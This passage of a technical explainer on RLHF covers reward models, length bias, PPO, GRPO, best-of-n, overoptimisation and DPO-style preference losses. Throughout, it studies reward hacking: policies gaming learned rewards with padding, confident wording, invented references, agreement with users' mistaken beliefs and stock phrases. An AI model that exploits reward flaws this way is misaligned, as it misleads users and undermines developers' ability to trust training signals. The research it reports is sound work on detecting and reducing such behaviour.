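| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On the WebGPT questions, 98% of the reward gain came from longer answers. That figure is uncertain because few answers after training were as short as those before it, which left few answers of similar length to compare. In a second run, a stronger KL penalty kept the average answer at 120 tokens. Length still accounted for most of the gain, but 15% came from higher rewards for answers of similar length.

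One control suggests that the length-only results are not simply due to the AI judges favoring long answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevents easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, so the policy has to become more descriptive.

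WebGPT's graders chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, so the labels alone don't explain why length mattered so much. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model could learn little from most of the comparisons. Those it learned with confidence were mainly ones the longer answer had won, and its confident mistakes were mainly on ones the shorter answer had won. It was right on 61.5% of held-out WebGPT comparisons, only about six points better than always choosing the longer answer.

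### Attempts to correct for length

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for each extra word or token. When Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty during reinforcement learning, training failed on two of the three datasets because the reward stopped rising.

Balancing the data, so that longer answers won and lost equally often, had mixed results. On Stack Exchange, it led to shorter answers, which the AI judges preferred to those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

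Later methods try to estimate how much of a score is due to length and remove only that part. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, since an extra sentence may not always add the same amount of reward. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) subtract the reward model's average hidden state for concise correct answers from its average for wordy correct ones, which gives a direction that represents wordiness. They then remove that direction from every hidden state before the last layer computes the score.

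Tests of five reward models show that their bias about answer length has changed since 2023. The tests used school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several of the newer ones, trained on data selected to prevent this, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

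Removing the wordiness direction narrowed the gap in both cases, but the practical gain was small. When reward models chose the best of 64 answers to held-out mathematics questions, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Mathematics is also a convenient test because padding doesn't change whether an answer is right. The right length is much harder to judge for an open-ended answer, such as an explanation of a financial crisis.

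Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a leading reward model and a penalty on length. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became more confident in its wording and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty. Reward models also favour confident wording and agreement with the user, so a policy that can no longer gain reward from length may plausibly turn to those instead. One experiment on a small model can't show how common this is.

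Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature. To find out, researchers have to examine the answers the policy gives after training, and measure other features as well as length. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published correction methods and found that none had enough reported evidence of this kind.

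### Testing reward models

Researchers usually test a reward model by having it score several answers to a question and checking whether the best one gets the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, built from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In most of its six domains, the model must pick the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%.

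The factual domain has 475 prompts. Some wrong answers are ordinary mistakes by language models, and others come from models told to insert subtle errors. Two AI judges checked each answer separately, and the team kept only the answers both judges agreed on.

| Reward model | Type | Factual score | Average of six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5, 72B) | AI judge | 87.2 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | Single score | 84.6 | 84.1 |
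| Claude Opus 4 | AI judge | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Allen Institute reward model (Llama 3.1, 70B) | Single score | 81.3 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI judge | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AI judge | 67.4 | 77.7 |

These results are from 2025, though Fein and colleagues reported in 2026 that the Skywork model still led the overall ranking. Even the best models in the table picked a wrong answer about one time in seven or eight. The domain is probably easier than real use, because requiring two AI judges to agree removes many answers with hard-to-spot errors. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can catch fairly plain mistakes, but it is little evidence of how the model would do on specialist questions that would fool the judges too.

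Another domain tests ties, where a question has several correct answers, such as "red" or "green" when a model is asked to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, reinforcement learning would push the policy towards one particular colour more strongly than towards being correct.

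### Whether better scores give better models

A reward model's test accuracy is a good guide to how well it chooses among finished answers. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and had each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with how well the chosen answers did. Scores in the factual domain, one of six in RewardBench 2, were the best predictor. The correlation was weaker for PopQA, one of the seven benchmarks, which tests factual recall.

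Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The team used 17 reward models to train policies, starting each policy from the same model, which averaged 54.1 across nine benchmarks. Very poor reward models produced poor policies. But reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good policies, which averaged around 60 on the nine benchmarks, as long as the reward model matched the policy.

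Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. These mismatches did more damage than a lower reward model score. Some of the reward models with the highest test scores barely improved the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), an earlier study, had found a negative correlation between the top reward models' scores on the first RewardBench and the quality of the policies trained with them.

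Part of the reason is that accuracy measures only the order of answers, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between their scores. A reward model that ranks answers correctly but scores them almost equally gives the policy little to learn from. The policy's answers also change during training and may stop resembling those in the test. Optimising a policy too strongly for a flawed score can make its answers worse, a problem called overoptimisation.

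Malik and colleagues suggest that developers train a reward model for reinforcement learning by applying the top-ranked model's training recipe to a model from the same family as the policy, rather than downloading the top-ranked model itself.

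## Optimising answers against a reward model

To improve answers with a reward model, developers can use its scores to train the language model, or they can leave the language model unchanged, sample several answers to each question and return the highest-scoring one. With either method, scores can keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

### The objective

For each question x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

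E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first part is the average reward of the policy's answers y. The second is the KL penalty, where π_ref is the reference model, usually the fine-tuned model as it was before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

with the sum running over all possible answers. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. Its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one.

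Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why developers don't only maximise reward. If reward were the only objective, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring answer every time, even with a perfect reward model. In practice, models trained this way become repetitive and less fluent. Korbak and colleagues argue that a spread of possible outputs is useful even for a task like translation, where a user may want only the best one, because it gives a measure of the model's uncertainty.

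### The ideal solution

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that π* maximises the objective by rewriting the objective as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when the policy equals π*.

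Suppose a model has just three answers to the question of why bread goes stale faster in the fridge:

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames dry air (wrong) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Says that cold affects starch (vague) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Explains how starch re-forms crystals (full) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing these by their total, 2.79, gives the new probabilities. Halving β squares the multipliers, so the full answer gains much more probability.

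A policy that always gave the full answer would earn a reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be log(1/0.2), or 1.61. At β = 1 it would score 0.39 on the objective, less than the unchanged reference model (0.70) and the ideal policy (1.03).

The calculation only reweights answers that the model could already give. If the model had always given dry air as the cause, no value of β would have produced the answer about starch. Real language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability, so in practice the obstacle is that some answers are very rare. A fourth answer with a reward of 4 and a reference probability of one in a million would rise to a probability of about one in 50,000 at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the policy would give it more than 99.9% of the time. A weak penalty can therefore make a very rare answer dominant, whether it is excellent or merely fools the reward model. The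 same reweighting tends to make any feature that goes with higher scores more common, including agreement with a user's mistaken belief.

Training only approximates this solution. A policy learns from the answers it samples, and early in training it is unlikely to sample an answer whose probability is one in a million. Training on one question also changes the answers to others, an effect the formula does not include.

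### PPO

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because there are far too many possible answers. Developers instead move the policy towards the solution in many small steps. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general algorithm that its researchers had introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). One round works as follows:

1. The policy generates answers to a batch of questions, token by token.
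2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The reference model computes how likely it would have been to choose each token, and the training program subtracts β · (log π − log π_ref) from the reward at that token. Averaged over many answers, these deductions add up to the KL penalty.
3. A value model estimates, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The difference between the reward that follows and this estimate is the token's advantage. If the value model predicts 0.9 halfway through an answer and the rest earns 1.4, the advantage there is +0.5.
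4. The program makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit.
5. The program also trains the value model to predict the rewards more accurately, and the next round begins with new answers.

The limit in step 4 comes from the formula that PPO maximises for each token:

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A]

Here A is the advantage and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the answer. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range. ε is typically 0.1 or 0.2 (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*).

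If a token starts with a probability of 0.10 and ε = 0.2, a positive advantage stops raising that probability once it passes 0.12, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once it falls below 0.08. The limit doesn't apply when the probability has moved the wrong way, so the token still has its full effect on the update. Lambert notes that developers commonly make one to four updates with each batch. The limit has no effect on the first update because ρ is still exactly 1.

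Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, but the changes from a thousand batches can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty limits the total movement because it measures the policy's distance from a fixed reference model. According to Lambert, many developers who train with verifiable rewards now leave the penalty out. One plausible reason is that a program that checks a sum is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

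### GRPO

PPO's value model is expensive. It is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out, and Lambert adds that researchers haven't settled on a good way to train one from a language model. DeepSeek introduced an alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average score in place of the value model's estimate. The advantage of answer i is

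A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers to a question about bread score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update uses the same clipping as PPO and usually includes the KL penalty as a separate term.

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If a long answer contains one false sentence but still scores above its group's average, training makes the false sentence more likely along with the rest. PPO's value model can in principle separate good passages from bad ones, although it also learns from a single score at the end of the answer.

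An answer is reinforced if it scores above its group's average, so whether "I don't know" is reinforced depends on the other answers the policy sampled. When every answer in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes this for problems that the policy always or never solves, where only the KL term affects the update.

A learned reward model seldom gives identical scores, but dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences between them. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.02 produce the same advantages as 0, 1, 1 and 2, so differences that may be noise count as much as real ones. Some researchers have proposed removing the division, but Lambert warns that this would give less weight to hard questions where only one sampled answer is correct, which may be the most useful to learn from.

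### Best-of-n

Best-of-n needs no further training of the language model. For each question, the model generates n answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. With four samples in the bread example, the chance of returning the full answer is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59. The chance is 0.35 for the vague answer and 0.06 for the wrong one. These probabilities are close to those of the ideal policy at β = 1.

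The KL divergence between best-of-n answers and the model's ordinary ones is log n − (n − 1)/n, as long as no two answers tie. That is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each extra nat therefore takes nearly three times as many samples.

| | PPO | GRPO | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models needed for training | Policy, reference, reward, value | Policy, reference, reward | None beyond the reward model |
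| Credit within an answer | Varies by token | Same for every token | Not applicable |
| Cost of each user's question | One answer | One answer | n answers, all scored |

Best-of-n is easy to set up but takes a lot of compute to run. A service that receives a million questions a day and uses best-of-16 has to generate 16 million answers a day, instead of the one million a trained policy would generate. The method makes sense for experiments, or where better answers justify the extra compute. OpenAI used it for the strongest version of WebGPT, and Lambert says that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the winning answers, which gives later users some of the benefit with only one sample per question. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more answers per question.

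### How too much optimisation makes answers worse

A reward model can be reasonably accurate on a model's usual answers but inaccurate on its rare ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a good, a mediocre and a bad answer, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference model gives the good and mediocre answers 49% of the time each, and the bad one 2% of the time. The reward gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to a spurious feature.

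Suppose the spurious feature is an impressive but invented reference, which only the bad answer contains. If the feature counts as 1 for that answer and 0 for the others, the three rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The ideal solution then gives:

| β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
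| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Quality rises at first because the reward model prefers the good answer to the mediocre one, and there are many mediocre answers to replace. Once few of them are left, the only way to gain more reward is to give the bad answer, which the reward model scores highest, more often, so quality falls. This rise and fall is called overoptimisation. Lambert lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!", repetition, hedging and constant apologies among its signs in early chat models.

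### Gao and colleagues' measurements

Measuring overoptimisation with human graders would take a huge number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the graders with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used 90,000 of them to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and scored the answers with the gold model.

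The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, simple formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

PPO: R = d(a − b·log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model; a determines the early gains and b the later losses. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

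Larger proxies had lower values of b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons produced a substantial gain, but going through the same comparisons four times did not help.

A larger policy didn't overoptimise faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from better answers and gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a safe KL limit for one method is little help in setting one for the other.

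Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one had the same effect as stopping training early, and the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Lambert, however, writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance. The question remains open, because Gao and colleagues caution that their result could be sensitive to the training settings.

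Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers that are unlike those in the reward model's training data. A bias towards length, for example, can do more harm once answers grow longer than those in that data. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score could not cause the fall, because it would only slow the rise in the true score, not reverse it. If the true score and the noise had equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of true score.

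The experiment leaves out labeller error, because it treats the gold model's scores as correct when that model only predicts what labellers prefer. If a fluent, false answer fooled the labellers and the gold model also scored it highly, the experiment would count it as an improvement. The true peak for questions that graders can't check could therefore come earlier than it does in these curves.

### Newer evidence

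Gao and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it in newer models trained with rubrics. On medical questions of a different type from those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. The score used for training rose to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

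Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with current models to find out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and either selected from them with best-of-n or reweighted them by exp(reward/β), as in the ideal solution.

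The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the theory behind the formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter. The pattern held even after the team randomly reversed a third of the labels.

The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained only 57.1%. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better.

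Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for how far to optimise. The KL budget should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 more nats, or roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-n. The theory treats answer quality as random draws from a bell curve, and the team didn't train any policies in the experiments. They found each peak by looking at the gold score, which developers with real users can't do.

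Researchers disagree about whether overoptimisation is inevitable. Lambert calls it "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that an imperfect reward doesn't have to lead to overoptimisation. If every score is off by the same amount, for example, the ranking doesn't change and best-of-n still picks the best answer. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

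That objection is mathematically correct, but reward models trained on human comparisons don't make errors of that kind. They have known biases towards particular kinds of answer, such as long or confidently worded ones, and optimisation can produce more of these answers.

### Delaying the fall

Besides training a larger reward model on more comparisons, developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes. These include the odd answers the policy has started to give, so graders can mark them down. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their PPO formula. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than after a single round. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would more than double the gain in gold score. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round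 and that the distances add up, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

Another approach updates the reward model without new human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. Its method feeds information from the policy's hidden states to the reward model during training, because these states differ between normal answers and answers that exploit the reward. Developers can also combine several reward models, so that exploiting a flaw in one raises an answer's score less. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out some of a rubric's criteria during training.

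Developers also need to notice when quality starts to fall. Lambert describes an experiment in which Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Developers can use a second reward model to detect a policy that exploits peculiarities of the first, but not one that exploits a mistake the graders share.

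## Training directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a loss computed on the comparisons alone has the same ideal solution as RLHF.

### The derivation

The ideal policy formula gives the best policy for a known reward. DPO rearranges it to find the reward for which a given policy would be best.

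1. Take the logarithm of π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) and solve for the reward:

   r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

2. Substitute this reward into the Bradley-Terry probability, σ(r_A − r_B).

3. Subtract. Z(x) depends only on the question, so β log Z(x) is the same for both answers and cancels:

   P(A beats B) = σ(β log[π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)])

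Z(x) was the one part of the formula that nobody could compute, and comparisons don't require it.

The earlier bread example confirms this. At β = 1, the ideal policy raised the full answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.53, which adds 0.97 to its logarithm. It lowered the wrong answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.18, which subtracts 1.03 from its logarithm. These changes differ by 2, which equals the difference between the two answers' rewards.

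To train a policy π, DPO makes the graders' actual choices as probable as possible, just as a reward model does:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)])

Here y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. Each logarithm measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's log-probability compared with the reference model. This logarithm times β acts as the answer's reward, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. Before training, both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69.

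Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. As with a reward model, the push is stronger when the scores rank the pair wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. For example, predicting a 73% preference takes a gap of 1 between the two logarithms at β = 1, but a gap of 10 at β = 0.1.

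DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and the policy generates no text during training. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and replying in single-turn dialogues.

### When a good answer becomes less likely

Suppose β is 0.1 and a grader has chosen the short answer about starch over the longer one that blames dry air. The table shows two possible results of training.

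| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability, starch answer | +2 | −1 |
| Change in log-probability, dry-air answer | −3 | −6 |
| Margin between implicit rewards | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In case 1, the starch answer becomes 7.4 times as likely. In case 2, it falls to 37% of its original probability, yet the loss is the same because it depends only on the gap. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other answers have become more likely in case 2. These might be rewordings of the starch answer, or they might give the plastic bag as the cause. In long answers, small drops in token probabilities can add up to a large fall. If each token of a 300-token answer becomes 2% less likely, the answer's log-probability falls by about 6.

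In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement. They reproduced it in a very simple setting, where a model outputs one token to indicate agreement or disagreement with a statement. They trained each model with DPO on a single statement and repeated this for each of ten statements.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
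|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space, but also "Yes" |

The probabilities are averages, taken where the fall was largest. In the first row, the change is harmless because the model still agrees. In the last row, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

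This happens because the two answers are similar. A model picks its next token by comparing its hidden state with a list of numbers for each token, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar lists. Training towards "No" and away from "Never" cancels much of what the two tokens share, such as their negative meaning. Tokens that match what remains can then become more likely, even if they mean the opposite of "No".

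For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measured how similar the two answers in a pair were by adding up the hidden states across each answer and comparing the totals. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons. The more similar the answers were by this measure, the more the chosen answers' probability fell, and with the least similar pairs it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the effect. The fall in probability is a problem because developers prefer on-policy pairs, whose answers are often very similar.

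Razin and colleagues tried to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. DPO instead cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the rate. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly raises the chosen answer's probability, also raised it, but by less.

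*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers also fell sharply on test data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises an answer's probability when the answer wins more often than the current policy implies. An answer that graders choose 70% of the time will therefore lose probability if the policy already implies an 80% win rate.

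Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary use, since DPO has improved many models' scores on general tests. They also say that when answers are long, it is hard to describe which ones become more likely, so the risk for detailed factual explanations is unclear.

### IPO, for near-certain preferences

Most comparisons have only one grader, so in the data one answer wins 100% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% chance of winning requires an infinite difference in reward. DPO's loss keeps falling as this difference grows, so with enough training DPO can push the rejected answer's probability towards zero at any β, even if one grader in five would have preferred that answer.

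Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this problem. They argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less from it because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores from becoming extreme. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a fixed target:

L = (log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] − 1/(2β))²

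At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which is the gap in both bread cases above. IPO would stop widening the gap there, while DPO would continue. But IPO, like DPO, gives both cases the same loss, and Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with IPO too.

The target is also relative to the reference model, so IPO's loss can reach zero while the rejected answer is still more likely than the preferred one, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. In the bread example, this would happen if the reference model made the dry-air answer more than about 150 times as likely as the starch answer.

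Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on artificial problems with two to four possible answers. If two answers start out equally likely and one is always preferred, DPO learns to give that answer 100% of the time at any β. IPO gives it 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, so its penalty still works as intended.

### KTO, for single ratings

Chatbot users click thumbs up or down far more readily than they compare two answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, learns from such single ratings. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In its default form, the losses are

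Good answer: L = 1 − σ(β(r − z))

Bad answer: L = 1 − σ(β(z − r))

where r is log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] and z estimates the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model. To reduce the loss, training has to raise a good answer by more than this general drift.

The loss flattens at both ends, so answers with extreme values of r hardly affect training. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this helps when the label is wrong, but that it may also keep the model from learning hard but correct examples. For question answering, those could include accurate answers on specialist subjects that have a low probability under the model.

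In their experiments, they split each preference pair into one good and one bad example. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it still did better than DPO after they discarded 90% of the good examples. On a Mistral model, KTO trained on only one answer per question won 63% of comparisons with reference answers, and DPO won 60%, but the margins of error overlap.

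The gain from replacing DPO with KTO depended on the kind of question. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 58.2% to 58.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Supervised fine-tuning alone had reached 57.2% on MMLU.

### ORPO and SimPO, without a reference model

DPO's reference model takes up a lot of memory during training, and it isn't used to generate answers for users. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, point out that DPO rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, while the answers users get depend only on what is likely under the policy. After DPO training, the chosen answer had a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

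SimPO uses that average as the reward:

L = −log σ(s · log π(y_c|x) / |y_c| − s · log π(y_r|x) / |y_r| − γ)

Here |y| is the answer's length in tokens, s is a scaling factor and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should outscore the rejected one. Dividing by length matters because each extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. When Meng and colleagues left the division out, the model tended to produce long, poor answers.

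ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Its loss is

L = −log p_c − λ log σ(log[p_c / (1 − p_c)] − log[p_r / (1 − p_r)])

where p is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The first term raises the chosen answer directly, and the second widens its lead over the rejected one.

Neither loss has a KL penalty. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy close to its starting point, and report that the KL divergence stayed low.

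They compared the methods on two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. The figures are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 open-ended prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge.

| Method | Main change from DPO | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | – | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| IPO | Fixed target for the gap | 11.8% | 20.3% |
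| KTO | Single ratings | 13.1% | 24.5% |
| ORPO | No reference model, one stage | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| SimPO | No reference model, average per token | 21.5% | 32.1% |

SimPO's lead comes from a test run by its inventors, and it largely disappears on MT-Bench, another test of chat answers, where most methods scored almost the same. The ranking also varies between tests. KTO scored below DPO here but above both DPO and ORPO in the tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, who conclude that no single loss is best everywhere. An AI judge's preference is also weak evidence of whether an answer is true.

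### Preference pairs for factual accuracy

DPO needs only pairs of responses with one marked as better, and a program can do the marking. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used pairs labeled this way to train for accuracy without human labels. Human labels are expensive because professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes per generated biography.

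The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to generate ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions. GPT-3.5 split every response into separate claims, and a program scored the responses in one of two ways. One used FactScore, in which a small model checks each claim against Wikipedia and the response's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports.

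The other version used no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. This relies on models answering more consistently when they are correct, so it can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

Two answers to the same prompt formed a preference pair whenever their scores differed, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 7B.

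| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (ordinary RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO with Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
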